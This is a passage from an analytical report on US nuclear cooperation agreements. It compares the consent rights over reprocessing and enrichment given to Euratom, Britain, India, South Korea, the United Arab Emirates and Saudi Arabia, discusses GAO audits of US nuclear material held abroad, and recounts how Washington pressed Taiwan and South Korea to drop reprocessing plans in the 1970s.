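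If American officials think a plutonium storage facility is badly guarded, they can demand immediate consultations. Euratom must then fix the problem or move the plutonium to another listed facility. GAO observed that neither side has an express right to order the other to act. This arrangement is a weak form of the advance approval that Section 123 requires, because the United States approves a standard and Euratom decides which facilities meet it.

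### How the United States could suspend its consent

The United States can suspend its consent to reprocessing and alteration if it has "objective evidence" that continuing would seriously threaten security or significantly increase the risk of proliferation. The situation must also be at least as serious as the agreement's examples, which include a nuclear test by a member without nuclear weapons, a material violation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a war that directly threatens the safeguards or protection of the plants. Officials must first consult the European Commission at cabinet level, and only the President can make the decision.

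The agreed minute rules out suspension over differences about fuel-cycle policy, so a president's opposition to reprocessing would not be sufficient grounds. Like the US agreement with Japan, the Euratom agreement allows suspension only in extreme cases and for the shortest time necessary.

The Euratom agreement puts two further obstacles in the way of suspension that Japan's does not. First, a suspension must cover all the Community's reprocessing and alteration of US-obligated material, so the United States cannot suspend consent for a single plant or country, even if the problem is confined to one. Lennartz thought the damage to European industry would be great enough to strongly deter an American president from acting.

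Second, Euratom can limit the effect of a suspension by applying the old terms to part of its material. When the 1960 agreement expired, officials drew up an inventory of US-obligated material in Europe. During a suspension, Euratom may treat an equivalent quantity as subject only to the old agreements, which had no consent right over reprocessing.

Suppose the inventory included 1,000 tonnes of spent fuel, and Euratom held 1,500 tonnes of US-obligated spent fuel when the suspension began. Euratom could go on reprocessing 1,000 tonnes, and the suspension would stop it from reprocessing only the other 500. The allowance refers to an equivalent quantity, so it does not appear to shrink as Europe uses up the original material. Lennartz called this one of Euratom's major achievements in the negotiations and expected a suspension to do European industry no significant harm. That seems to weaken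 his argument about deterrence, because if the allowance works as he describes, a suspension would damage Europe less but also achieve less.

If the United States suspends its consent for a lesser reason, Euratom can end cooperation or terminate the agreement. The United States can also stop cooperating after a material violation, and it has the usual right to demand its material back. Before using either right, it must consult Euratom and allow time for correction.

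### Was the veto only nominal?

Greenberg argues that long-term consent left the United States with "little control" over reprocessing and plutonium in Japan and Euratom. He sees the 1995 agreement as the end of almost twenty years in which the executive branch dismantled the restrictions Congress passed in 1978.

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Euratom's negotiators. The Commission told member governments that the American consent would be "de facto irrevocable" in normal circumstances. GAO, which did not share the Commission's interest in the outcome, also found it "difficult to envision" a situation serious enough for suspension.

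Clinton described the terms very differently in his message to Congress, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Proposed Agreement for Cooperation in the Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* (1995). He called the controls "very stringent" and wrote that either side could suspend approval if reprocessing no longer met the criteria in US law. The agreement's text fits the Commission's description better. For instance, a plant might stop meeting the US test for timely warning without anyone having broken a treaty or caused an emergency serious enough to allow suspension.

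The administration argued more convincingly that the new agreement improved on the old one. Under the old agreement, the United States had no consent right over European reprocessing to suspend, so even a right it would hardly ever use was a gain. Clinton also pointed out that all the members were close allies or friends, had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and accepted Euratom's inspections. Jackson (1995), then chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, recommended approval in a letter to the President, citing the members' non-proliferation credentials and advanced nuclear industry. The Commission had opposed the Japanese agreement seven years earlier.

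But the United States gave up some control over exports of its material from Europe. Under the old agreement, it could consider each export separately. It agreed to stop doing so for low-enriched uranium going to listed countries, which the Commission counted as a major improvement for European trade. The United States also got little new information. GAO reported that officials were negotiating for an annual figure for American material in the whole Community, which would not show how much was in each country or plant.

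A stronger veto probably would not have prevented much proliferation in Europe in 1995. All the listed reprocessing plants were in France and Britain, which already had nuclear weapons. Plutonium in Germany, Belgium and other members without nuclear weapons was a harder question, because there the United States was relying on inspectors and on thirty years of political stability. Clinton had a strong case for trusting these governments in 1995, but his approval also covered plants that did not yet exist and countries that had not yet joined. GAO had objected to a similar open-ended approval for Japan, but in 1996 it found that the Euratom agreement met the consent requirements and noted that Congress had not restricted advance consent since the Japanese case.

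### The end of the thirty years

The agreement's first thirty-year term ended on 12 April 2026. It then renews for five years at a time unless one side gives six months' written notice before a term ends. Neither side seems to have given notice by the October 2025 deadline, and Kerr and Nikitin still listed Euratom among the active agreements in September 2026, with automatic five-year renewals. The current term therefore runs to 12 April 2031, and Congress did not have to review the agreement again.

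Ending the agreement would not simply return the United States to case-by-case consent. Safeguards, the promise of peaceful use, physical protection and the retransfer controls would survive, but the two sides would have to negotiate over whether the reprocessing terms did too. If they failed to agree, the old rules would again apply to the material in the 1995 inventory, and an arbitration tribunal would decide about the rest. The whole agreement would stay in force until the two sides settled the matter or the tribunal ruled. If the tribunal decided that the American controls had ended, the United States could demand the return of the material concerned, but would have to pay for it.

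### Britain outside Euratom

Britain left Euratom along with the European Union in January 2020 but remained under its rules until the end of that year. Britain and the United States had prepared for this by signing their own 123 agreement on 4 May 2018. Its preamble refers to continuing the cooperation that had taken place under the Euratom agreement (UK Government, 2018). The new agreement took effect on 31 December 2020, so there was no repeat of the 1996 lapse.

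Britain kept advance consent for Sellafield but is no longer part of the single territory. Sending uranium from Britain to a Dutch or French plant used to be a transfer within one party's jurisdiction, but it now counts as a retransfer. The consent to reprocess is also less useful now, because Sellafield stopped reprocessing in 2022. Britain still has a large stock of separated plutonium there, so the terms on storing and altering it still matter.

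The British agreement lasts until 31 December 2050 and, unlike Euratom's, does not renew automatically. To continue full cooperation after that, the two governments will have to negotiate another agreement and send it to Congress.

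## Why do India, South Korea and Saudi Arabia have different terms?

Section 123 requires every partner to accept US consent rights, but negotiators settle when, if ever, the United States gives its consent and whether the partner promises anything more. Euratom and Japan obtained approval for whole industries. In 2008 India obtained consent in principle, which it could use only after meeting certain conditions. South Korea settled in 2015 for a commission to discuss the most sensitive activities, and the agreement that Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026 provides for a two-year study. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing. India has nuclear weapons but got better terms than South Korea, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, which is odd if the aim is to give the safest partners the best terms.

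### India: consent first, conditions afterwards

India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its 1974 nuclear test helped bring about the 1978 Act, and it tested again in 1998. Because it keeps its weapons programme outside IAEA safeguards, it could not meet the requirement for safeguards on all its nuclear activities. In 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act, which let the President waive several of the usual rules for India. A second law approved the agreement, which took effect in December 2008 with a term of forty years.

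Article 6 allows India to enrich American uranium up to 20 percent without further US approval. It also contains US consent to the reprocessing of US-obligated material, but that consent takes effect only after India builds a new national reprocessing plant and the two governments agree on procedures for running it. The plant must be under IAEA safeguards and handle only safeguarded material. This keeps US-obligated plutonium out of India's older plants, some of which have served its weapons programme.

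The agreement also required talks on the procedures to begin within six months of either government's request and finish within a year. American officials had already agreed that India could reprocess, so they could bargain only over how it would do so.

The two governments signed the procedures on 30 July 2010 as a subsequent arrangement under Section 131. The arrangement covers two new plants, although the main agreement had mentioned only one. Kerr and Nikitin note that it lets American officials inspect the physical protection at both plants, and that any further plant for fuel from American reactors would need a new arrangement.

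Congress's 2008 law required a special review of the Indian arrangement. The arrangement could not take effect until 30 days of continuous session had passed, twice as long as for an ordinary reprocessing approval. Congress could block it by joint resolution, but did not. Because a president could veto such a resolution, the special review gave Congress more time but not much more power.

The 2010 arrangement lets either government suspend reprocessing only in exceptional circumstances, such as a serious threat to national security or to the physical protection of a plant. The suspension must be as short as possible, and if it lasts more than six months, the two governments must discuss compensation for the harm to India's economy. A new Indian nuclear test would probably matter more than these terms, because US law would then require a halt to nuclear exports unless the President waived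 the requirement. India could still argue against ending cooperation, because the 2008 agreement requires the two governments to consider first whether India was responding to a changed security environment or to similar actions by other states.

India does not appear to have completed either plant. The delay has mattered little, because there is hardly any new American fuel to reprocess. The Arms Control Association points out that no American company has sold India a reactor since the agreement, although the Bush administration promoted the agreement partly as a way to win such sales.

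### South Korea: a commission and a long study

South Korea is a US treaty ally with more than twenty power reactors. It belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has accepted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors more information and wider access, including to places a government has not declared. In these respects it resembles Japan much more than India, and South Koreans have long complained that Japan may reprocess while they may not.

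That complaint delayed a new 123 agreement for years. The old one was due to expire in 2014, but the two governments could not agree on reprocessing and enrichment, so they extended it by two years. The replacement took effect on 25 November 2015 for twenty years, with automatic five-year renewals.

South Korea mainly wanted approval for pyroprocessing, which uses an electric current to separate the components of spent fuel in molten salt. The plutonium stays mixed with other elements, so South Korean scientists argued that the product would be much less useful for weapons. American officials treated pyroprocessing as a form of reprocessing because a country with the plant and the mixture would be much closer to having pure plutonium than a country with only spent fuel.

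In the 2015 agreement, the United States gave South Korea advance consent to examine spent fuel and carry out the early steps of pyroprocessing, which turn the fuel into metal, at existing laboratories. It withheld consent for electrorefining, the later step that collects the plutonium. The agreement also allowed South Korea to send spent fuel to Britain or France for reprocessing. South Korea may enrich US-obligated uranium to less than 20 percent only if the two governments consult through a new high-level commission and then agree in writing. South Korea's vice foreign minister and the US deputy energy secretary chair the commission.

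A joint study that began in 2011 was supposed to help settle the pyroprocessing question. It examined whether the method was technically workable, affordable and compatible with non-proliferation. When the study ended in 2021, South Korea still did not have consent for electrorefining.

The United States changed its position at a summit between President Trump and President Lee Jae Myung in October 2025. In a joint fact sheet that November, it supported "the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. That support was subject to the 123 agreement and US law, so the fact sheet did not itself approve either activity. The fact sheet also covered hundreds of billions of dollars of South Korean investment in the United States and American support for South Korean nuclear-powered submarines. Any American fuel for the submarines would need a separate legal basis,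 because the 123 agreement bars military use.

According to the Arms Control Association, the United States and South Korea were negotiating the scope of an enrichment programme by September 2026, but the United States will not transfer its own enrichment technology. South Korea would have to develop centrifuges (the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium) or get them from another supplier. Sheikh complains in *What Washington’s Nuclear Gamble with Saudi Means* that Washington has repeatedly turned South Korea down on enrichment. This complaint was fair until November 2025 but is now out of date.

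### The Emirates: giving the option up

The United Arab Emirates had no reactors when it signed its agreement in 2009. It promised that it "shall not possess sensitive nuclear facilities within its territory", and had to bring the Additional Protocol into force before the United States would license exports. If the Emirates enriches or reprocesses anything, the United States can end cooperation and demand the return of what it supplied and of plutonium made with it. This right of return is wider than in ordinary agreements.

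A State Department spokesman called these terms "the gold standard" in 2010, and they are still known by that name. Taiwan accepted a similar renunciation in its 2014 agreement, although Kerr and Nikitin describe the terms as unique to the Emirates. In a Carnegie Endowment commentary, *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, Menton (2026) counts the Emirati and Taiwanese agreements as the only two of the 26 in force that meet the standard.

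The Emirates made sure its neighbours could not easily get a better deal. In an agreed minute, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2020), the United States promises the Emirates terms "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those of any other country in the Middle East. If a neighbour gets better terms, the Emirates can ask the United States to discuss amending their agreement. The clause does not automatically release the Emirates from its existing terms, and Congress would have to review an amendment.

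The Obama administration presented the Emirati agreement as a model for the region but did not apply it to every country. In December 2013, after an internal review, it announced that it would consider each partner individually. Vietnam's 2014 agreement contains no binding renunciation of enrichment and reprocessing, only a statement in the preamble that Vietnam intends to buy its fuel on the international market. At the same time, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, American negotiators were insisting on a binding renunciation from Jordan and Saudi Arabia.

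### Saudi Arabia: permission to study the question

Saudi Arabia did not give in. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, signed the agreement on 20 July 2026, and his Saudi counterpart signed two days later. The administration sent it on 24 August to Congress, which has printed it as House Document 119-191.

#### What the text allows

The central clause covers uranium supplied under the agreement or produced with equipment supplied under it. As the Arms Control Association quotes it, this uranium may be enriched "if the parties agree in writing", following a Joint Enrichment and Conversion Study. Conversion turns uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. The study starts when the agreement takes effect and lasts two years. The two governments will examine safeguards, proliferation risks and costs, and any development or demonstration of the technology will take place in the United States.

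If both governments then agree, a Saudi plant could enrich uranium to 5 percent. Enriching it to as much as 20 percent would require a further study of that level. The two governments would also have to negotiate procedures for the plant and, if it used American technology, complete the domestic approvals for transferring that technology. The clause does not oblige the United States to agree. In this respect it is weaker than India's consent in principle and closer to South Korea's position in 2015.

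The terms on reprocessing and retransfer are more ordinary. According to *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026), a brief from the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, Saudi Arabia may not reprocess spent fuel or alter sensitive material without prior US approval. It also needs US consent for any retransfer. Section 123 requires these case-by-case consent rights.

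Saudi Arabia has not accepted the Additional Protocol. Instead, it negotiated a bilateral safeguards agreement with the US, which IAEA inspectors would carry out if the agency's board approves it. The inspectors could enter "covered sites", where the two countries cooperate, on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already at the site. Saudi Arabia would also have to give the IAEA a ten-year plan for its fuel-cycle work.

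Two confidential side letters reportedly commit Saudi Arabia to American suppliers for some period. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium on its own or with another partner after ten years if the study does not support an American-built plant. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) repeats this report, but the public text does not show whether it is correct.

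#### The administration's case

The administration argues that the deal combines strong controls with a large market for American companies. In the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), Wright promises "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation" and a partnership worth many billions of dollars. Westinghouse, the American reactor maker, would probably benefit most. The agreement contains everything Section 123 requires, so it needed no exemption.

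Officials also deny having approved enrichment. Wright told reporters there was no reason to bring it to Saudi Arabia in the near term because "they don't even have a nuclear reactor yet." The State Department's proliferation assessment acknowledges that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has threatened to acquire a nuclear bomb if Iran does, but it gives weight to later Saudi promises to keep the programme peaceful.

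The strongest argument for the deal is that Saudi Arabia could otherwise buy reactors from other suppliers, which have historically demanded fewer assurances than the US. Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies have all been asked to bid for its first two reactors. Volpe and Miller (2018), in *Geostrategic Nuclear Exports*, had already doubted that insisting on the gold standard was the best way to compete with Russia and China.

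Some independent specialists found the published text reassuring. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *What a US-Saudi Arabia Nuclear Agreement Could Mean* collects the views of several scholars at Columbia University. One concludes that the United States has an "effective veto" over both enrichment and reprocessing, largely because Saudi Arabia appears to have promised to work only with American companies. Another expects a "hundred-year hug" of American regulation and practice. Both think the current administration is unlikely to finish the steps needed for enrichment. The dates support this view, because if the agreement takes effect in late December 2026, the study will end only weeks before the next president takes office in January 2029.

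#### The critics' case

Critics worry most that inspectors would miss secret nuclear sites. The bilateral agreement covers sites linked to American cooperation, which a covert programme would presumably avoid, whereas the Additional Protocol covers the whole country and helps the IAEA look for secret sites. This matters especially for enrichment, because a government can hide centrifuges in a small building or underground. Wright defended leaving out the Protocol by claiming that only two US partners had accepted it. Menton points out that all but two have, and the exceptions, Argentina and Brazil, have their own regional inspection system.

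The limits of 5 and 20 percent also offer less protection than they seem to. Most of the work of enriching uranium is done in the early stages, when there is a lot of uranium-238 to remove. By the standard measure, if the plant's waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235, reaching 5 percent takes about 70 percent of the work needed for weapons-grade uranium, and reaching 20 percent takes about 90 percent.

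The administration may try to keep Saudi staff away from the technology by having Americans build and run a "black box" plant. The Arms Control Association warns that information could leak during the study or through the Saudi regulator, and that Saudi Arabia could seize the plant if relations broke down.

Critics dispute the argument about rival suppliers, at least for enrichment. FDD finds no public evidence that Russia or China offered Saudi Arabia enrichment technology. Both countries belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has 48 exporting countries as members. Its non-binding guidelines call for the Additional Protocol, or a suitable regional arrangement, before anyone supplies an enrichment plant. Russia also makes money by selling fuel for the reactors it builds, which gives it a reason not to help customers make their own.

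The consent right over retransfers also has problems. The State Department acknowledges in its assessment that Saudi Arabia lacks comprehensive export controls. One of the Center on Global Energy Policy scholars adds that Saudi Arabia has reportedly transferred American conventional weapons without permission. The same scholar thinks it unrealistic to expect a government that broke the agreement to return a reactor.

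#### How strong is the veto?

Critics exaggerate when they call the agreement permission to enrich, because a later administration would still have to agree in writing. South Korea's experience shows that a joint study can last years without leading to consent, and that leaders can then change the policy for reasons largely unrelated to the study's findings.

But they are right about the Additional Protocol, and the "effective veto" is weaker than it sounds. The American consent right would not cover a Saudi plant that used foreign centrifuges and Saudi uranium. An exclusivity promise could rule out such a plant, but the details of any such promise are confidential. If the report about the ten-year fallback is correct, the United States can prevent Saudi enrichment for only ten years. The Emirati agreement avoids this problem because it bans enrichment wherever the material comes from.

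As of 3 December 2026 the agreement was not yet in force. The Arab Gulf States Institute expected it to take effect later that month, because blocking it would take enough votes to override a veto (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). The Democrats won both chambers in November, so the next Congress could still obstruct exports by passing new conditions or withholding money. The bilateral safeguards agreement must also be in force before any nuclear material or equipment goes to Saudi Arabia, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows*. Trump has added the condition that Saudi Arabia first recognise Israel by joining the Abraham Accords, but this isn't in the agreement's text.

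### Risk or bargaining power?

The table compares the six partners' terms for US-obligated material.

| Partner | Type of consent | Reprocessing at home | Enrichment at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom (1996) | Programmatic | Approved at listed plants | Approved up to 20 percent |
| Japan (1988) | Programmatic | Approved at listed plants | Approved below 20 percent |
| India (2008) | In principle, with conditions | Approved at two new safeguarded plants, once built | Approved up to 20 percent |
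| South Korea (2015) | Programmatic for early steps only | Later steps need further agreement | Below 20 percent, if both agree in writing |
| Saudi Arabia (not yet in force) | Case by case | Needs US approval | Up to 5 percent after one study and 20 percent after another, if both agree in writing |
| United Arab Emirates (2009) | None, because it renounced both | Banned | Banned |

Proliferation risk explains some of the differences. Japan and most of Euratom are among the safest partners and have some of the freest terms. Risk also explains why American negotiators accepted a vague statement from Vietnam but demanded a binding promise from Jordan. It helps explain South Korea's terms too, because the country had a secret weapons programme in the 1970s and admitted in 2004 that its scientists had separated a little plutonium and enriched a little uranium without telling the IAEA. A reprocessing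 plant there would also have undercut a 1992 declaration in which both Koreas promised not to have one.

India's terms are much harder to explain this way. The best argument is that India already had nuclear weapons and its own reprocessing plants, so a safeguarded plant for American fuel would add little to the danger. This argument is coherent, and it resembles the "significant increase" test in Section 131, which also compares new risk with existing risk. But it implies that a country can get better terms by building nuclear weapons first.

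Saudi Arabia and the Emirates are the clearest evidence that risk doesn't explain the differences in terms. They are neighbours, and neither had a power reactor when it signed. The Emirates accepted the Additional Protocol and got the strictest terms of all. Saudi Arabia got a route to enrichment even though it refused the Protocol and its leader has talked openly about acquiring a bomb.

Bargaining power explains these two cases better. *What We Know About the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (Leber and Menton, 2026) reports that Saudi officials insisted on a better deal than the Emirates had, which is partly why the talks took so long. By 2026 the United States wanted orders for its struggling reactor industry. It also wanted to keep Gulf governments on its side during the war with Iran, after Saudi Arabia had been attacked for hosting American forces. According to PBS's *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal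 could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn*, the administration was aiming for 20 nuclear deals worldwide.

Any country that got good terms can be said in hindsight to have had bargaining power. A fairer test is to look at what else changed when a country's terms did, since its history and location stayed the same. Between 2015 and 2025, the United States went from withholding support for South Korean enrichment to giving it, in a package that included a huge investment in American industry. Nothing obvious had made the enrichment safer. American negotiators stopped insisting on the gold standard for Saudi Arabia after the crown prince had made his threat. In both cases, the partner's leverage grew or Washington's priorities changed, without any clear fall in risk.

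Both explanations fit the fact that Euratom, Japan and India had working reprocessing plants before they negotiated their current agreements, while South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates did not. Refusing consent to a country that already has a plant does less to prevent proliferation, because the country has the skills and may have other fuel to reprocess. The United States also loses more goodwill and trade by refusing. Whether a partner already had a plant probably explains more of the differences in the table than its trustworthiness does, though it can't explain why Saudi Arabia got better terms than the Emirates.

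#### The argument about unequal treatment

The Saudi agreement meets the rules in Section 123, which have not changed. Sheikh argues that the deal shows Washington treating its own rules as negotiable, but Washington negotiated away only a policy that went beyond the law, which most partners never had to accept. There is also a good case for unequal terms, since identical ones would mean either refusing Japan what it has safely done for decades or allowing every new partner to do the same.

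Different terms cause trouble because governments compare them. South Korea has pointed to Japan, and Saudi Arabia to the Emirates. Each exception gives the next country a precedent, and FDD names Turkey and Egypt as possible candidates. Another Center on Global Energy Policy scholar is less worried, and suggests that other countries copying the Saudi safeguards might improve on present practice. That would be true of a country that otherwise refused any extra inspections, but 146 Additional Protocols are already in force, so for most countries the Saudi model would mean weaker safeguards.

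The Emirates has the clearest grievance and is the only one of these partners with a written promise of equal treatment in its region. Once the Saudi agreement takes effect, the Emirates can ask the United States for its own enrichment study. American officials would then have to explain why the Emirates should have fewer options than Saudi Arabia, which held out, when the Emirates accepted every condition.

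## Have consent rights changed what other countries do?

Consent rights can change what partners do only if American officials know roughly where US-obligated material is and partners believe that Washington might refuse a request. Auditors found in 2011 that officials could not say where most of the weapon-usable material was, and formal refusals are hard to find. The United States did stop Taiwan and South Korea from reprocessing in the 1970s and 1980s, but it relied mainly on their need for American protection, loans and fuel, and less on its consent rights.

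### Does the United States know where its material is?

For its 2011 audit, GAO read all 27 nuclear cooperation agreements then in force and studied the government's database of nuclear exports. The auditors also visited facilities in four countries and reviewed records of US security visits dating back to 1974. They asked several offices in the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a current inventory of US nuclear material abroad, but none of them could produce one.

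The US government had tried once to count its highly enriched uranium overseas, after Congress demanded a report in 1992 and allowed 90 days for it. An estimated 17,500 kilograms were abroad, enough for several hundred bombs. Officials verified the location of 1,160 kilograms, less than 7 percent. US figures matched the partner's in 22 cases and differed in 6. In another 8, the partner did not answer in time.

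The other 93 percent was unverified, but not necessarily missing. If those 36 cases covered all the uranium, the 22 that matched averaged about 53 kilograms each and the other 14 averaged more than a tonne, so the uncertainty was about a few very large holdings. Energy Department officials told GAO that more than 10,000 kilograms were in reactor fuel in Germany, France and Japan, so most of the unverified uranium was probably with close allies. The 1993 report promised further work on the mismatches, but GAO found no sign that anyone had updated it.

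Most agreements let the United States ask a partner for its inventory, but US officials compared records every year with only five partners, and only one of the five gave figures for each facility. The annual report on Japan was 69 pages long, while the one on Euratom, which then had 27 member countries, was one page. Australia checks its figures with every partner every year. The United States cannot get the missing information from IAEA inspectors, because they do not record which supplier's conditions apply to the material and they keep each country's figures confidential.

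A partner might reprocess or move material without asking for US consent. If American officials do not know that a plant holds US-obligated plutonium, they have no reason to notice that the partner never asked. GAO concluded that nobody could tell whether the United States was fully exercising its rights of approval.

#### Visits to check security

American teams made 55 visits to foreign sites from 1994 to 2010, or about three a year. The sites met international security guidelines on 27 visits and failed on 21, and the results of the other 7 are unknown. After 13 of the 21 failures, the teams took at least five years to go back.

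US officials aimed to visit every country that held enough US weapon-usable material to require the strictest protection at least once every five years. They met this goal for two countries and missed it for 21. The failure rate among the sites they did visit may make foreign security look worse than it was, since they gave priority to places where earlier teams had found problems. But the agreements gave the teams no right of entry, so they could go only where the partner country let them.

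#### The agencies' reply

The Departments of Energy and State and the Commission disagreed with GAO. They argued that a full inventory was impractical and unnecessary, and that IAEA safeguards already tracked the material. They also warned that partners would demand the same information and access in return. For example, Australia would have to report on a few facilities holding American material, while the United States would have to report on hundreds holding Australian material. The State Department added that its teams had been able to enter every site they had asked to see.

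The Commission had a good point that the exact amount of plutonium in spent fuel does not matter much if the fuel is sitting in a pool under safeguards. But it also acknowledged that knowing the inventory was "very important" for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which were GAO's main concern. The State Department's answer is weaker, because a perfect record of access means little if teams do not ask to visit. GAO identified 12 facilities that had received large quantities of American highly enriched uranium but had never had a visit.

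Reporting to partners was a burden, but probably a manageable one. GAO says the Energy Department responded to a later audit by developing a report that tracks foreign obligations at each American facility.

#### What changed afterwards

The Energy Department finished an initial inventory in June 2013 and found that more than 13,000 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium remained abroad, according to a 2015 GAO audit. Security had improved, and about three-quarters of the sites that teams assessed between 2009 and 2015 met the guidelines. But 11 important sites, which together held more than 3,500 kilograms, had not had an American visit in at least twenty years.

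The US government made less progress on plutonium, the main concern of the consent right over reprocessing, and still had no inventory of it in 2015. Two years later, officials told GAO that they had begun to compile one and that it would take several years. The State Department declined to ask for a right of entry in new agreements because it did not think partners would accept one. That was probably too pessimistic, since India had agreed in 2010 to let American officials see the security at its planned reprocessing plants.

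### Has it ever refused?

The published record is too incomplete to show whether consent rights have changed what other countries do, because the Energy Department announces only the requests it intends to approve. From what is known, outright refusals seem to be rare. The executive branch approved Japan's requests to use plutonium, although it delayed the start of the Tokai plant and at least one shipment. It withheld consent for the later stages of South Korean pyroprocessing. The United States does not appear to have suspended any of the programmatic consents it has given.

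US consent rights can have an effect even if Washington seldom uses them, if partners drop plans they expect it to reject. Such plans rarely become public. The best evidence comes from declassified American papers on two governments that wanted reprocessing plants in the 1970s, when both depended heavily on the United States.

### Taiwan

In 1972 the CIA judged that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to make and test a nuclear device, though it doubted that Taiwan would go on to build weapons. Taiwan had just bought a research reactor that could produce enough plutonium for two bombs a year. The documents are in Burr (2007), *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, a collection from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

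The reactor and its fuel came from Canada, so the plutonium it made was not US-obligated in the ordinary way, and US consent rights gave Washington little control over the most dangerous material on the island. Taiwan's power reactors were American, but the first was not due to start until 1977. The State Department (1975) argued in a May cable that Taiwan had no commercial need for a reprocessing plant because it would have no significant quantity of spent fuel from these reactors until the mid-1980s. This also meant that the United States would have very little to refuse consent to for about ten years.

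So American officials used other threats. When they learned in 1973 that Taiwan was talking to Belgian and French companies about a reprocessing plant, they warned Taiwan that it was putting all nuclear cooperation with the United States at risk. The foreign minister replied that Taiwan had "definitely dropped" the idea. In 1976, American officials had evidence that Taiwan was secretly trying to get the technology, and Taiwan promised to "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". Within months, its nuclear research institute was in contact with a Dutch company about reprocessing. An inspector, probably from the IAEA, then found that the research reactor's fuel pond had an exit port that was not under safeguards.

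In March 1977 the Carter administration demanded that Taiwan shut down the reactor for the time being, end all work that could lead to weapon-usable material and transfer all its plutonium to the United States. It also demanded that Taiwan put every present and future nuclear facility, including those supplied by other countries, under its agreement with the United States. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo gave in to these demands the following month. This gave the United States control over Canadian-supplied facilities that its own rights had not covered, so in this case American pressure produced the stronger legal rights rather than resulting from them.

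Part of the pressure came from supply, because Taiwan was about to start its first American power reactor and needed American licences for it. But the United States also protected Taiwan against China, and this probably mattered more. Chiang complained in 1978 that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", and he attributed this to Taiwan's vulnerability and its unusual relationship with the United States.

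Even so, Taiwan kept testing what the United States would allow. In 1978, American officials suspected it of secret enrichment work. In 1982, the two sides agreed to move the research reactor's spent fuel to the United States, but the reactor kept running. *Taiwan Research Reactor TRR Spent Fuel* (Negroponte, 1986), a State Department memorandum, reports that about 2,000 spent rods were still in storage in March 1986. The reactor discharged 180 rods a year, so this was about eleven years' worth.

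The effort ended in January 1988, when the institute's deputy director, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, disappeared from Taiwan with his family. Burr treats this as evidence that the CIA had recruited agents inside the programme. American officials then visited the institute and found a shielded laboratory for handling radioactive material. The laboratory broke Taiwan's earlier promises, though no one had yet separated any plutonium there. The Reagan administration made Taiwan dismantle it and close the reactor.

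A consent right works only if the other government asks for consent, and the people running Taiwan's secret work did not intend to ask. Inspectors and spies discovered the work. American rights did matter for a smaller stock of separated plutonium, because the United States had supplied it. Washington demanded this plutonium back, as the Institute for Science and International Security recounts in *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*.

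### South Korea

South Korean President Park Chung Hee authorised work on nuclear weapons technology in late 1974, and his government arranged to buy a pilot reprocessing plant from France. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr 2017) collects the American documents on what followed.

Consent rights came up early, but mostly as a question about what control the agreement gave over the reprocessing of American fuel. A State Department cable reports that people in the department and in Congress were asking this because the United States had not yet decided whether to license the first load of fuel for Kori-1, South Korea's first power reactor. Kori-1 did not start up until 1977, so at the time South Korea, like Taiwan, had no spent power-reactor fuel that the United States could refuse to let it reprocess.

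A pending loan was much more useful. South Korea wanted $249 million in credits from the US Export-Import Bank for its second American reactor, Kori-2. *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a July 1975 memorandum by White House staff members Lodal and Elliott, describes a plan to warn South Korea that the French plant could endanger the loan and American nuclear assistance generally. The chairman of the responsible House subcommittee had already told the bank that financing the reactor would be unwise unless South Korea gave up the plant.

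When South Korea refused, State Department officials proposed a blunter warning, which was to withdraw the loan request and confirm that the United States did not intend to let South Korea reprocess fuel derived from American supplies. This is the closest example in these papers of a refusal of consent, and it came before there was anything to reprocess. In the *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott*, the same two staff members told Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, that the proposal would put "maximum pressure" on South Korea. They added that if South Korea gave way, Congress would be more likely to approve the loan and the Commission to license the fuel for Kori-1.

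The threat to refuse consent may have had some effect. South Korea's first two power reactors were American, so the French plant would have had little civilian purpose if the US had refused permission to reprocess their fuel. But refusal could not have stopped France from building the plant, and it would not have covered fuel from the reactor Canada was then selling to South Korea.

That is why the United States needed the other suppliers. Canada protested separately to South Korea, and American diplomats asked France to give up the sale. To reassure the French, the State Department told its embassies that it was not trying to keep France out of the South Korean market for ordinary reactors and fuel. Kissinger later agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow", according to the History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's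 Nuclear Ambitions*.

Park ended the French negotiations in January 1976. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA and the Bomb*, a CIA report attributes this to his wish to avoid friction in South Korea's alliance with the United States. He suspended the whole weapons programme that December, under heavy American pressure.

Later events also suggest that the alliance was the strongest influence. Some of the suspect work continued after 1976, partly in response to American plans to withdraw troops and nuclear weapons from South Korea. The consent rights had not changed, but American protection looked less certain, and interest in a bomb persisted. Loans and fuel gave Washington more leverage. The consent right probably helped a little by making the plant harder to justify as a commercial project.

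### What can the United States do about a breach?

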